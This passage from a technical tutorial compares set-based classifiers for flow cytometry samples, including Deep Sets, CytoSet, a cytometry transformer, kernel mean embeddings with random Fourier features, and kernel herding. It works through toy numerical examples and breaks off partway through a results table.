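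Each cell has several markers, so each element of the set is a vector of d values. Xie and Tong also state an approximate version of the Deep Sets theorem for fixed-size sets of vectors. By the dimension argument, a continuous summary that distinguishes all sets of M such vectors needs at least M·d numbers. Tal Amir and colleagues proved in 2023 that 2Md + 1 numbers are enough when the encoder uses a suitable smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid. For 10,000 cells and 12 markers, these bounds are 120,000 and 240,001 numbers.

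Amir and colleagues also showed that encoders built from ReLU units, whatever their size, can never distinguish all sets, because a ReLU network is linear within small regions of marker space. In such a region, two cells at x − h and x + h have the same summed encoding as two cells at x. This is the {0, 2} and {1, 1} problem on a smaller scale. More units make the regions smaller, which is enough for approximation.

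A Deep Sets model that pools 128 numbers is far below these bounds, so there are functions it cannot represent. It can still be large enough for cytometry. A function of the proportions of 50 cell types needs only 50 pooled numbers, however many cells are in the tube, and a diagnosis is unlikely to depend on an alternating sum over 10,000 sorted cells. Wagstaff and colleagues warn against treating M as a recommended size, because many functions need fewer pooled numbers and a network may learn more easily with a larger pool.

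### Maximum pooling and mean pooling

PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues published in 2017 for classifying objects from laser scans, has much the same structure as Deep Sets but pools with a maximum, so each pooled number comes from a single element. If the encoder outputs 128 numbers, at most 128 elements determine the result, and deleting the others doesn't change it. This works well for a scanned chair, whose shape is still clear from a few well-placed points. In a blood sample of 10,000 cells, at most 128 cells determine the prediction.

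The maximum discards how often each value occurs, and no encoder φ can recover this information. For example, the sets {0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1} have the same maximum for every φ, although their means differ. A sum can also approximate a maximum, so sums and means are more expressive for sets of a fixed size.

Christian Bueno and Alan Hylton proved in 2021 that, for sets of arbitrary size, constants are the only functions that both maximum-pooled and mean-pooled networks can approximate uniformly. To see why, we can start with a function f that belongs to both classes and any two samples S and T, then add more and more copies of T's cells to S.

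- Maximum pooling ignores copies, so the output stays at f(S ∪ T), the value for the two samples combined.
- Under mean pooling, the original cells of S become a negligible fraction, so the output approaches f(T).

Hence f(S ∪ T) = f(T). Exchanging S and T gives f(S ∪ T) = f(S), so f has the same value for every sample.

In practice sample sizes are limited, and two trained networks with different pooling can agree on every patient in a study.

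### Layers that let cells influence one another

In Deep Sets as described so far, the cells meet only at the pooling step. Zaheer and colleagues also designed layers in which they meet earlier. Such a layer takes one vector per cell and returns one vector per cell, and it is permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the input cells reorders the outputs in the same way. If hᵢ is the current vector for cell i, the layer computes

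hᵢ′ = σ( Λhᵢ + Γ Σⱼ hⱼ ),

where Λ and Γ are learned matrices and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The first term depends on the cell itself and the second is the same for all cells in the sample. Zaheer and colleagues proved, for one number per element, that a standard network layer is equivariant only if it has this form. Any other weights would treat some pair of cells differently from another pair, and so depend on their order. A variant replaces the sum with a maximum.

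A simple equivariant layer for one marker is hᵢ′ = ReLU(xᵢ − x̄), where xᵢ is a cell's marker value and x̄ is the sample's average. A cell with a marker value of 2 is encoded as 1 in a sample with an average of 1, and as 0 in a sample with an average of 3. This can help when a batch of antibody makes every cell brighter by the same amount, because the encodings do not change, but it also hides a real rise of the protein in every cell. CytoDx has a similar benefit and drawback because it replaces marker values with ranks, but there the analyst chooses the correction, whereas an equivariant layer learns it.

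Self-attention gives each cell its own summary of the others. The layer computes three vectors for every cell, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√m)

and m is the length of the queries and keys. The weights aᵢⱼ for each cell i add up to one, and a cell whose key matches qᵢ gets a large weight. Suppose that there is one marker and that query, key and value all equal the marker level. A cell with level 1 whose only companion has level 0 gives itself a weight of 0.73, so its new encoding is 0.73. If the companion has level 2, the weight on the companion is 0.73 and the new encoding is 1.73. Practical networks usually add the old encoding back in, which does not remove the dependence.

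Wagstaff and colleagues compare the two approaches using the example of a model that predicts whether a set of ingredients go well together. An encoder that processes pairs of ingredients can detect directly that garlic and vanilla clash, whereas if the encoder processes ingredients one at a time, the readout has to learn this from the pooled summary. The summary may contain all the necessary information in either case, but the clash is probably easier to learn from pairs. Processing pairs takes more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cells.

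### CytoSet

Stanley and Yi (2021), in *CytoSet*, applied stacked equivariant layers to cytometry. The network processes a sample as follows:

1. It takes a random subset of the cells, as a table with one row per cell and one column per marker.
2. The first equivariant layer replaces each cell's marker values with a vector of h learned numbers.
3. Further equivariant layers transform these vectors, still keeping one per cell.
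4. Mean or maximum pooling merges them into one vector of h numbers for the sample.
5. The readout converts this vector into a prediction, such as the probability of a disease.

Stanley and Yi varied the network's depth and concluded that much of its power comes from the equivariant layers. A deeper encoder can compute more complicated scores for single cells, and if Γ is not zero, it also gives the cells more opportunities to influence one another. Either effect could account for their conclusion, since a layer that processes every cell independently is also equivariant. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an equally deep network in which Γ is zero.

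*Conditional Similarity Triplets Enable Covariate-Informed Representations of Single-Cell Data* describes CytoSet as producing "more informative and interpretable embeddings" but later lists it among methods without biological interpretability. Both descriptions can be defended if they refer to different kinds of interpretability. A plot of the pooled vectors can show which patients resemble one another, but not which cells are responsible for the resemblance.

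### The Generalised Pretrained Cytometry Transformer

A newer design replaces these layers with self-attention. In *Towards a Cytometry Foundation Model*, Zhuang, Mashford and colleagues (2026) built the Generalised Pretrained Cytometry Transformer (GPCT), partly to handle data from laboratories that measure different markers. Their main data set has 14,014 mouse samples, measured with 16 panels, and only two markers appear in every panel.

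GPCT therefore starts with a list of 26 possible markers and describes each cell with 52 numbers. Half of them record whether the laboratory measured each marker, and the other half contain the measured values, with a learned substitute for each missing value. The network can thus distinguish an absent protein from an unmeasured one. It converts the 52 numbers into a vector of 128 numbers, and four layers of self-attention then update each cell's vector using those of the other cells. The network has no information about the cells' positions in the file, so their order has no effect.

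GPCT also uses attention for pooling, with a learned vector called a prediction token as the query and the cells supplying the keys and values. Each of four layers updates the token using a weighted average of the cells. A small network then computes the prediction from the token's final state. The weights show how much each cell contributes to each average, but they may not measure the cell's importance to the prediction.

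Zhuang and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, which needs no labels, they hide some marker values and train the network to predict them, along with each value's percentile in the sample and the density of cells with similar values. A value's percentile depends on the other cells in the sample, so this training directly rewards the encoder for using context. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and train only the attention pooling and the final network on the labels.

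For a sample of 7,000 cells, each attention pattern in the encoder contains 49 million weights, so four layers with four patterns each produce 784 million. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version without the encoder. In predicting the sex of mice, adding an encoder without pretraining lowered accuracy, and only the pretrained encoder raised it. These results suggest that the benefit does not come from context alone.

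### How the other cells change a cell's effect

Each B cell carries one of two proteins, a kappa or a lambda light chain. Healthy people have a mixture. The cells of a B-cell lymphoma descend from a single cell and so usually carry the same one, which makes a large excess of either type suspicious. A very small Deep Sets model can measure the imbalance. Let the encoder output (1, 0) for a kappa cell, (0, 1) for a lambda cell and (0, 0) for any other, and let mean pooling give the proportions a and b. The readout is

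ρ(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|.

Now replace one "other" cell with a kappa cell in two samples of 1,000 cells:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, lambda and other cells | 300, 100, 600 | 100, 300, 600 |
| Output before | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Output after | 0.201 | 0.199 |
| Effect of the kappa cell | +0.001 | −0.001 |

The encoder represents the kappa cell identically in both patients, and the two samples have the same output before the cell is added. But adding the cell counts towards lymphoma in one patient and against it in the other, because the first already has too many kappa cells and the second has too few.

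The general rule for a small change is that replacing a cell x with x′ changes the output by about

(1/n) · ∇ρ(μ) · ( φ(x′) − φ(x) ),

where μ is the pooled mean and ∇ρ(μ) is the list of the readout's slopes at that point. If the readout is linear, the slopes are the same for every patient, and each cell has a fixed score. If it is nonlinear, they depend on μ, and therefore on all the cells in the tube. A final sigmoid is harmless in this respect. It changes the size of the effects, but it always rises, so it cannot reverse their direction or change which cells matter most.

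The lymphoma model has only two sets of slopes, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a doctor could learn both. A readout layer with 128 ReLU units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination has its own slopes. A study's 100 patients can produce at most 100 of these combinations, and another patient may have one not seen among them.

Equivariant layers and self-attention add a second kind of dependence, because they make each cell's encoding depend on the other cells in the sample. With the earlier layer ReLU(xᵢ − x̄), followed by a plain mean and no readout, a sample with marker values 1, 1 and 4 has an average of 2, encodings of 0, 0 and 2, and an output of 2/3. If a second bright cell replaces one of the dim cells, the values are 1, 4 and 4, the average is 3, the encodings are 0, 1 and 1, and the output is still 2/3. The new cell adds an encoding of 1, but the higher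 average reduces the other bright cell's encoding from 2 to 1.

The encodings in this model average exactly to the output, so each one is an element's contribution. The model is still not an additive set classifier, because each contribution depends on the whole sample. In CytoSet and GPCT, the encodings can also depend on the whole sample, through several layers, and a nonlinear readout follows.

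None of this requires a large network. The lymphoma readout has six weights. According to Shan and colleagues, CytoSet usually has millions of parameters, which further obscures how it works, but the number depends heavily on the settings. If every layer has the two matrices Λ and Γ and the panel has 30 markers, two layers with h = 128 contain about 40,000 weights before the readout, and four layers with h = 512 contain about 1.6 million. The cells would still influence one another in the smaller network.

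An additive set classifier could have an encoder with a million parameters. Nobody could follow how it computes a cell's score, but the score would be a fixed function of that cell's own markers. A biologist could therefore map once which regions of marker space score high or low, and the map would hold for every patient. If the network instead let cells influence one another's scores, she might need a new map for each sample.

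## Scoring each cell with a kernel mean embedding

Shan and colleagues designed Cell Kernel Mean Embedding (CKME) to give every cell its own score without limiting that score to a simple function of the markers. Its encoder is a list of 2,000 waves across marker space, which the software draws at random. The model averages each wave over the cells of a sample, and together these averages approximate a well-understood mathematical object called a kernel mean embedding. A linear classifier then turns the 2,000 averages into a prediction. The classifier's weights, about 2,000 in all, are the only part of the model that is trained on the labels.

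### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two elements are. It must also equal an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) for some feature map φ, which may have infinitely many features. CKME is based on the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2γ ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two cells in marker space and γ is a constant that the analyst chooses. Identical cells have a similarity of 1. With γ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

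The kernel mean embedding of a sample is a function that gives, for any point z in marker space, the average similarity between z and the sample's cells:

μ_X(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, z).

The embedding is a smoothed map of where the cells lie. The earlier samples {0, 2} and {1, 1} have the same average but different embeddings. At z = 1 and with γ = 1, the embedding of {0, 2} is 0.61 and the embedding of {1, 1} is 1.

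A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never have the same embedding. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) explains that the RBF kernel is characteristic, so its embedding captures all the information about a distribution. For a tube of cells, the embedding determines which marker profiles occur and in what proportions, but not the number of cells, because duplicating every cell leaves the average unchanged.

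The distance between two embeddings is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. For {0, 2} and {1, 1}, this is 0.57 + 1 − 2·0.61 = 0.35.

Comparing exact embeddings takes a lot of computation. For two samples of 10,000 cells each, the kernel must be evaluated on 100 million pairs of cells, with one cell from each sample. A study with 96 such samples has 4,560 pairs of samples, so comparing them all would take more than 450 billion kernel evaluations.

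### Random Fourier features

CKME avoids the pairwise comparisons by giving each cell an explicit list of features:

φ(x) = ( sin(ω₁·x), …, sin(ω₁₀₀₀·x), cos(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω₁₀₀₀·x) ).

Each frequency ωⱼ is a list of random weights, one per marker, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/γ. The software draws the 1,000 frequencies once and uses them for every cell in every sample.

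These features approximate the RBF kernel because sin a · sin b + cos a · cos b = cos(a − b). The inner product of two cells' features is therefore

φ(x)·φ(x′) = Σⱼ cos( ωⱼ·(x − x′) ).

For normally distributed frequencies with variance 1/γ, the expected value of each cosine is exactly exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2γ), the RBF kernel, so the sum of 1,000 cosines is about 1,000 times the kernel. Wang, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features*, remove the factor of 1,000 by multiplying their features by √(2/D), where D is the number of features. Shan and colleagues leave this scaling out of their formula. The classifier can compensate with smaller weights, but a penalty on weight size then has less effect. With the scaling included, the approximation is typically off by about 0.02 for two very different cells.

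The 96 samples now require about 1.9 billion sines and cosines instead of 450 billion kernel evaluations. However, 2,000 averages cannot distinguish all possible distributions or, by the dimension argument for Deep Sets, even all samples of 167 cells with 12 markers. In practice, they only need to preserve the differences that help with prediction. Wang and colleagues proved that, for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights), the upper bound on the prediction error shrinks at the same rate as with the exact kernel if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of elements per set. Here, 2,000 features would be far fewer than the 100,000 cells per tube, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

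### From 2,000 averages to a score for each cell

Let μ be the average of φ(x) over a sample's cells. Shan and colleagues train a linear classifier on these averages, such as a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. It learns a weight for each feature, β, and a constant b. The output is

f(X) = μ·β + b = ( (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) )·β + b = (1/n) Σᵢ ( φ(xᵢ)·β + b ) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ),

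where s(x) = φ(x)·β + b. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, so each cell has an exact score that depends only on its own markers. The same step showed that mean-pooled CellCnn is an average of cell scores.

For a small example, take one marker, the two frequencies 1 and 2, and three cells with marker values 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the classifier has learned the weights in the first row and the constant b = −0.3.

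| | sin x | sin 2x | cos x | cos 2x | Score s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight β | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Cell with x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Cell with x = 1 | 0.841 | 0.909 | 0.540 | −0.416 | 3.25 |
| Cell with x = 3 | 0.141 | −0.279 | −0.990 | 0.960 | −2.25 |
| Mean of the three cells | 0.328 | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.515 | 0.23 |

The classifier computes its output from the bottom row: 2·0.328 + 0.210 + 0.183 − 0.515 − 0.3 = 0.23. The mean of the three scores is also 0.23. The cell with x = 1 moves the prediction towards the positive class, and the other two cells move it away.

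The score rises between x = 0 and x = 1 and is lower at x = 3, which a weighted sum of the raw marker cannot do. This is possible because the features are nonlinear in x, although the model is linear in β. With only these two frequencies, the score repeats every 6.28 units. A score built from a thousand random frequencies almost never repeats within the range of the data, so it can follow much more complicated shapes.

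The waves also respond to combinations of markers. Suppose sample P has cells (2, 2) and (0, 0), and sample Q has cells (2, 0) and (0, 2). The two samples have the same marker averages. For the frequency (1, −1), the cosine feature is cos(x₁ − x₂), which averages 1 in P and −0.42 in Q, so this feature alone separates them.

Two thousand weights may seem far too many for a study with fewer than 100 samples. However, an SVM with the usual penalty on squared weights always chooses a β that is a weighted combination of the training samples' embeddings. With the scaled features, the score at any point z is therefore approximately

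s(z) = b + Σₖ cₖ μₖ(z),

where μₖ is the embedding of training sample k. The coefficient cₖ is positive or zero for samples of the positive class and negative or zero for the others. With 80 training samples, the classifier has at most 80 such coefficients to choose. The formula also gives the scores a simple meaning: a cell scores high if it resembles the cells of the positive training samples more than those of the negative ones, with some samples counting more than others.

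Biologists have to interpret the cells' scores, because the individual weights in β have no biological meaning. Each weight applies to a random mixture of all the markers, and another random draw would give different weights, though similar scores if the number of features is large enough.

The bandwidth constant γ controls how quickly the score can change across marker space. Its square root is the distance over which two cells still count as similar. Shan and colleagues used γ = 1 or γ = 8, depending on the data set. If two cells differ by 0.5 on each of 30 markers, their similarity is 0.02 with γ = 1 and 0.63 with γ = 8, so the model treats them as nearly unrelated in the first case and as similar in the second.

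With a small γ, the waves are short and the score can separate populations that lie close together, but if γ is too small, hardly any cell in a new patient resembles a training cell. With a very large γ, the waves are almost straight over the range of the data, and the model approaches a regression on marker averages. The kernel also gives a one-unit difference the same weight on every marker, so the result depends on how the analyst scales the markers.

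### A lossless summary with a linear readout

Shan and colleagues write that CKME becomes interpretable without losing expressiveness. This is largely true of the cell scores, which can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of marker values with enough random features. But the model can combine the scores only by averaging them, even with a characteristic kernel.

In the lymphoma example, suppose one patient has 300 kappa and 100 lambda cells per 1,000, and another has 100 kappa and 300 lambda. If the cells are otherwise alike, a healthy person with 200 of each has an embedding exactly halfway between theirs, so a linear output for the healthy person is the average of the patients' outputs. If both patients are above the threshold for lymphoma, the healthy person must be too, whatever β is. The three embeddings are different, so the limitation comes from the linear readout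 rather than the embedding. A second, nonlinear kernel on the embeddings would remove this limitation, but the output would no longer be an average of cell scores.

### Kernel herding

Even with exact scores, a person cannot examine hundreds of thousands of cells. CKME therefore selects a small subset of each sample, usually 200 cells, and averages the features over only these cells. It selects them without using the label, to keep the subset's embedding as close as possible to the full sample's.

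The method is kernel herding, from Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*. The standard procedure is:

1. Compute μ, the mean of φ(x) over all cells in the sample, and set w₀ = μ.
2. Select the cell xₜ₊₁ for which the inner product wₜ·φ(x) is largest.
3. Update wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + μ − φ(xₜ₊₁), and return to step 2 until the subset is large enough.

Adding μ favours cells in dense regions, and subtracting φ(xₜ₊₁) discourages further selections near a cell that is already in the subset. Suppose that a sample has 60% A cells, 25% B cells and 15% C cells, with a similarity of 1 within a type and 0 between types. The inner products with w are then:

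| Selection | A | B | C | Selected type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.45 | A |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | C |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | A |

Each value increases by the type's share at every step, and the selected type's value also falls by 1. After five selections the subset is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, which is as close to the true proportions as five cells allow.

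Some electronic text versions of Shan and colleagues' CKME algorithm omit the minus sign before φ in step 3, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. With a plus sign, selecting an A cell would raise the value for A, and the subset would contain only A cells. The group clearly intended subtraction. It appears in the kernel form of the algorithm in *Distribution-based Sketching of Single-Cell Samples* (Baskaran, Ranek and colleagues, 2022), published as a companion to CKME, and in the code of sclkme, a later software package from the same laboratory.

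Standard herding can select the same cell more than once, and each selection counts in the theoretical average. The sclkme code updates w after a repeated selection but keeps only one copy of the cell, so the average over the final subset can differ slightly from the theoretical one.

Herding also qualifies the claim that every cell has its own contribution. The formula s(x) can score any cell, but only the selected cells enter the average, and whether a cell is selected depends on the rest of the sample. CKME is therefore additive over the 200 selected cells but not over the whole tube.

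### Are 200 herded cells as good as 40,000 random ones?

Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the distance between the embeddings of the herded subset and the full sample shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of selected cells. For randomly drawn cells, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. They concluded that matching m herded points takes on the order of m² random ones. Baskaran and colleagues repeat the claim for cytometry. Taken at face value, it means that 200 herded cells represent a sample as well as 40,000 random cells.

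The faster rate, however, requires the mean μ to lie strictly inside the set of all weighted averages of the feature vectors φ(x), with a ball of some radius r around μ also inside the set. Under this condition, the length of w stays bounded. The error after t selections is roughly that length divided by t, so it falls as 1/t.

*On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms* (Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski, 2012) proved that no such ball exists for a continuous kernel with infinitely many features on a closed and bounded region. The exact RBF kernel is of this type. Without the ball, the known guarantee for herding is only 1/√t, the same rate as random sampling. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings*, a 2026 paper on a different application, also obtains this slower rate for the Gaussian kernel.

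CKME has only 2,000 features, and Bach and colleagues found that the ball exists in finite dimensions under reasonable conditions. But the error bound is 2R²/(r·t), where r is the ball's radius and R is a bound on the length of the feature vectors, so a small ball makes the bound weak. Grünewälder (2022), in *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)*, derives a guaranteed radius from the direction in which the features vary least. If CKME's features are scaled to length 1 and vary in all 2,000 directions, the smallest variance is at most 1/2,000, and the guaranteed radius is at most half that, or 0.00025. With these numbers, the fast bound is better than the slow one only after about 8 million selections. The true ball may be larger than the guaranteed one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the fast rate within the first 200 cells.

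Grünewälder also describes a limit on every selection method. When points have enough dimensions d, some sets of n points have no equally weighted subset smaller than √(dn)/2 that represents them to within about 1/√n, roughly the accuracy of n random draws. If 36 markers are enough dimensions for this result to apply, the limit for 40,000 cells is 600, three times the size of CKME's subset. This is a worst case, though, and real cells form clusters that are probably easier to summarise.

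Experiments suggest that herding has a real but smaller advantage. On artificial data with five dimensions, Chen and colleagues measured rates close to 1/m. When they compressed 100,000 versions of a spam filter's parameters, the error fell roughly as m^(−0.75). Matching the precision of the whole collection required about 7,000 herded points by one estimate and 3,000 by another, rather than the 316 predicted by the square-root rule. Matching only its classification accuracy required about 20 herded points or 200 random ones. If the rate of m^(−0.75) held for cytometry and the constants were equal, 200 herded cells would be worth about 2,800 random ones.

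### What herding and the random features contribute

Shan and colleagues tested the parts of CKME on data from the HIV Vaccine Trials Network (HVTN), which contains 96 samples of T cells stimulated with one of two HIV proteins.

| Summary of each sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean random features, 200 herded cells | 90.7% |
| Mean random features, 200 uniformly drawn cells | 80.3% |
| Mean marker values, herded cells | 64.2% |

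The version with raw marker averages also used herded cells, so the 26-point gap between it and the full model comes from the random features. This is strong evidence that the HVTN classes differ in more than their marker averages. It also shows that a purely linear cell score does badly on this data set, a comparison that was missing for CellCnn.

Herding accounts for another 10 points, or about 10 of the 96 samples. Sampling noise is a plausible reason. If a population makes up 2% of a tube, 200 random cells contain four of its cells on average, but often two or six. A difference between 2% and 3% would usually be lost in this noise. Herding keeps the proportions of the common populations much more stable. Accuracy levelled off at about 50 herded cells, so the differences that matter in these samples seem to be fairly coarse.

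The comparison does not show that CKME needs herding for its accuracy. Drawing 10,000 random cells instead of 200 would cut the sampling noise by a factor of seven. CKME could also use every cell, since herding starts by computing μ, the exact quantity that the linear classifier needs, and then approximates it. Computing μ takes one pass through the data, and selecting 200 cells takes about 200 more passes. Herding can save time for slower methods that use the subset afterwards. For CKME, its main benefit is that the prediction depends on few enough cells for a person to plot and inspect.

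### Rare cells

Mean pooling dilutes a rare population in proportion to its frequency. If 0.1% of the cells belong to a disease-related type, they change the output by

0.001 × (s_rare − s_rest),

where s_rare and s_rest are the average scores of the rare cells and of all the others. To raise the output by 0.5, the rare cells must score 500 points above the rest. The random features are flexible enough to represent such a score in principle, but it requires very large weights, which the classifier's penalty discourages. As with mean-pooled CellCnn, a small shift in the common cells can also drown out the signal.

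Sub-selection makes the problem worse. If 0.1% of the cells are rare, a uniform draw of 200 cells includes at least one rare cell only 18% of the time. When the subset has none, their contribution is zero. When it has one, that cell makes up 0.5% of the subset, so the rare cells count five times too much.

Baskaran and colleagues argue that herding must preserve rare cell types, because a subset without them could not represent the original sample. This argument holds only if the similarity measure is sensitive to rare cell types. With features scaled to length 1, removing a population that makes up 0.1% of the sample moves the embedding by at most about 0.0014. The embedding of 200 random cells typically differs from that of the full sample by up to 0.07, about 50 times as much. Herding can therefore omit the rare population and still match the sample very closely.

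Suppose the idealised herding example has three common types and one rare type at 0.1%. The four inner products always add up to 1, so the largest is at least 0.25. The rare type's value starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.001 per selection, so herding cannot select it before the 250th cell. Real cells vary within each type, which spreads the values more thinly, so herding may select a rare cell earlier, but it is not guaranteed to do so within the first 200.

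Other methods of choosing a subset favour rare cell types instead. Geometric Sketching divides marker space into boxes of equal volume and samples them evenly, and Hopper keeps adding cells that differ from those already chosen. Both distort the frequencies that a mean-pooled classifier depends on. In Baskaran and colleagues' plots, the herded cells follow the overall distribution more closely than the cells from either of these methods. This is a clear advantage for a population that makes up 5% or 10% of the cells, but a faithful subset of 200 cells is too small to represent the leukaemic blasts that CellCnn found at 0.1% with maximum pooling.

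## What a sum of per-element scores cannot represent, and designs that go further

CKME can only average its cell scores, however flexible they are. Because of this last step, there are some labels that no additive set classifier can represent, whatever its encoder. Several designs avoid this limit by letting elements combine in more complicated ways, and they differ in how much of the model a person can still interpret.

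### Linear in the sample's composition

As in the first toy sample, a mean of cell scores is each type's proportion p(t) times its score s(t), added over all types:

f = Σₜ p(t)·s(t).

With continuous marker values, the sum becomes an integral of the score s over the sample's distribution. The output is linear in that distribution however complicated s is, because the proportions only multiply fixed scores.

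As in the lymphoma example, the output for an equal mixture of two samples, P and Q, must therefore be exactly halfway between their outputs:

f(½P + ½Q) = ½f(P) + ½f(Q).

A sum of scores behaves in the same way, with cell counts in place of proportions.

### Exactly one expanded cell type

Suppose people are ill when exactly one of two cell types, A and B, has expanded from 10% to 30% of their cells. This rule is an "exclusive or".

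| Person | A | B | Other | Label | Mean score if s(A) = s(B) = 1 | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | Healthy | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Healthy | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | Ill | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 60% | Ill | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two healthy people have an average composition of 20% A, 20% B and 60% other. So do the two ill people. For any choice of scores, therefore,

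f(1) + f(2) = 0.4·s(A) + 0.4·s(B) + 1.2·s(other) = f(3) + f(4).

If persons 3 and 4 are both above a threshold τ, the right-hand side exceeds 2τ. If persons 1 and 2 are both below it, the left-hand side is less than 2τ. These can't both be true, so an additive classifier gets at most three of the four people right. With a threshold of 0.3, the scores in the table get three right and wrongly classify person 2 as ill.

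The number of errors an additive classifier makes depends on how common each composition is. If very few healthy people have both types expanded, as person 2 does, the classifier will do well.

The readout from the lymphoma example, here |p(A) − p(B)|, separates the groups perfectly. A doctor can still understand the gap between A and B, but whether a cell widens or narrows it depends on the patient, as in the lymphoma example.

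### The variance of a marker

Diseases can also change how much cells differ from one another. The variance of a marker within a sample is

mean(x²) − (mean x)².

Variance is the mean of x² minus the square of the mean of x, where x is a cell's measurement. The first term is a mean of cell scores, but the second is the square of a mean. The two-cell samples {0, 0}, {2, 2} and {0, 2} have variances of 0, 0 and 1. The third sample is an equal mixture of the other two, so an additive classifier must give it an output halfway between theirs and can't label only that sample ill. For example, if each cell's score is x², the mean scores of the three samples are 0, 4 and 2.

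Additive models can measure the spread around a fixed value c, because

mean of (x − c)² = variance + (x̄ − c)².

This works well if the average x̄ is close to c in every patient. An analyst could make the averages equal by subtracting each sample's mean, but a cell's score would then depend on the other cells in the sample, as it does with CytoDx's ranks. Alternatively, the model can average both x and x² over the cells, and its readout can compute the variance by subtracting the square of the mean of x from the mean of x². This model is not additive, but anyone who understands variance can interpret it.

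### When addition is enough

An additive classifier suffices when the label depends on whether a weighted count of cells crosses a threshold. For example, the rule "more than 20% of the marrow cells are blasts" gives blasts a weight of 1 and all other cells a weight of 0. Weights may differ between cell types and may be negative. A classifier that sums the scores instead of averaging them can also represent the rule "at least one leukaemic cell".

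There is a statistical argument for addition too. Suppose the cells of every ill person are independent draws from one distribution with density p₁, and those of every healthy person are independent draws from another with density p₀. The best possible classifier then applies a threshold to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole tube,

Σᵢ log( p₁(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ) ),

which is a sum of cell scores. If type A makes up 20% of cells in ill people and 5% in healthy people, an A cell scores log 4 = 1.39 and any other cell scores log(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. The sum is positive when A cells make up more than about 11% of the tube.

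Real patients with the same disease have different distributions of cells. In the toy example, person 3 has too many A cells and person 4 too many B cells, so no single p₁ describes both. An additive model can still work when patients vary, but it is no longer guaranteed to be the best model.

### A second kernel, applied to whole samples

CKME's classifier is linear in the embeddings. Muandet, Dinuzzo and colleagues (2012), in *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines*, proposed an SVM that can also apply a second, nonlinear kernel to the embeddings themselves. They call the kernel on individual elements the embedding kernel and the kernel on whole samples the level-2 kernel. A Gaussian level-2 kernel is

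K(P, Q) = exp( −‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / 2h² ),

where ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ is the maximum mean discrepancy between the samples and h is a bandwidth. The classifier's output for a new sample X is

f(X) = b + Σₖ αₖ K(Pₖ, X),

with one learned coefficient αₖ for each training sample Pₖ.

This solves the problem with A and B cells. Suppose the embedding kernel gives a similarity of 1 to cells of the same type and 0 to cells of different types. A person's embedding is then just the list of proportions. The squared distance is 0.24 between the two healthy people and 0.08 between any other two people. With 2h² = 0.08, the level-2 similarities are e⁻³ = 0.05 for the healthy pair and e⁻¹ = 0.37 for every other pair. If the ill people have coefficients of +1, the healthy people have coefficients of −1 and b = 0, the outputs are

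- 1 + 0.37 − 0.37 − 0.37 = 0.63 for each ill person,
- 0.37 + 0.37 − 1 − 0.05 = −0.31 for each healthy person.

A threshold of zero separates the ill people from the healthy people. With a linear level-2 kernel, the same coefficients would give zero for every sample, because the two groups' embeddings have the same sum.

Muandet and colleagues also describe what each kind of classifier can represent when the elements lie in a closed and bounded region. A classifier with a linear level-2 kernel and a sufficiently flexible embedding kernel can approximate the average of any continuous element score, and nothing else. A classifier with a Gaussian level-2 kernel and an embedding that loses no information can approximate any continuous function of the distribution, as Christmann and Steinwart proved in 2010.

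What remains readable is the comparison with other patients. Each term αₖK(Pₖ, X) is the exact amount that one training patient adds to the output, so a doctor can see that a new tube resembles those of, say, three patients with the mutation. She can't see which cells are responsible for the resemblance. The model does imply a score map for the cells, but only for one sample at a time:

s_X(z) = (1/h²) Σₖ αₖ K(Pₖ, X) · ( μₖ(z) − μ_X(z) ).

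Replacing a cell x with a cell z changes the output by about (s_X(z) − s_X(x))/n. In the example of four people with 1,000 cells each, replacing one "other" cell with an A cell raises person 1's output by about 0.005 and lowers person 2's by about the same amount.

### How much the second kernel helps

Wang and colleagues compared linear and Gaussian level-2 kernels on 41 real data sets, using a Gaussian embedding kernel throughout.

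| Average accuracy over 41 data sets | Linear level-2 kernel | Gaussian level-2 kernel |
|---|---|---|
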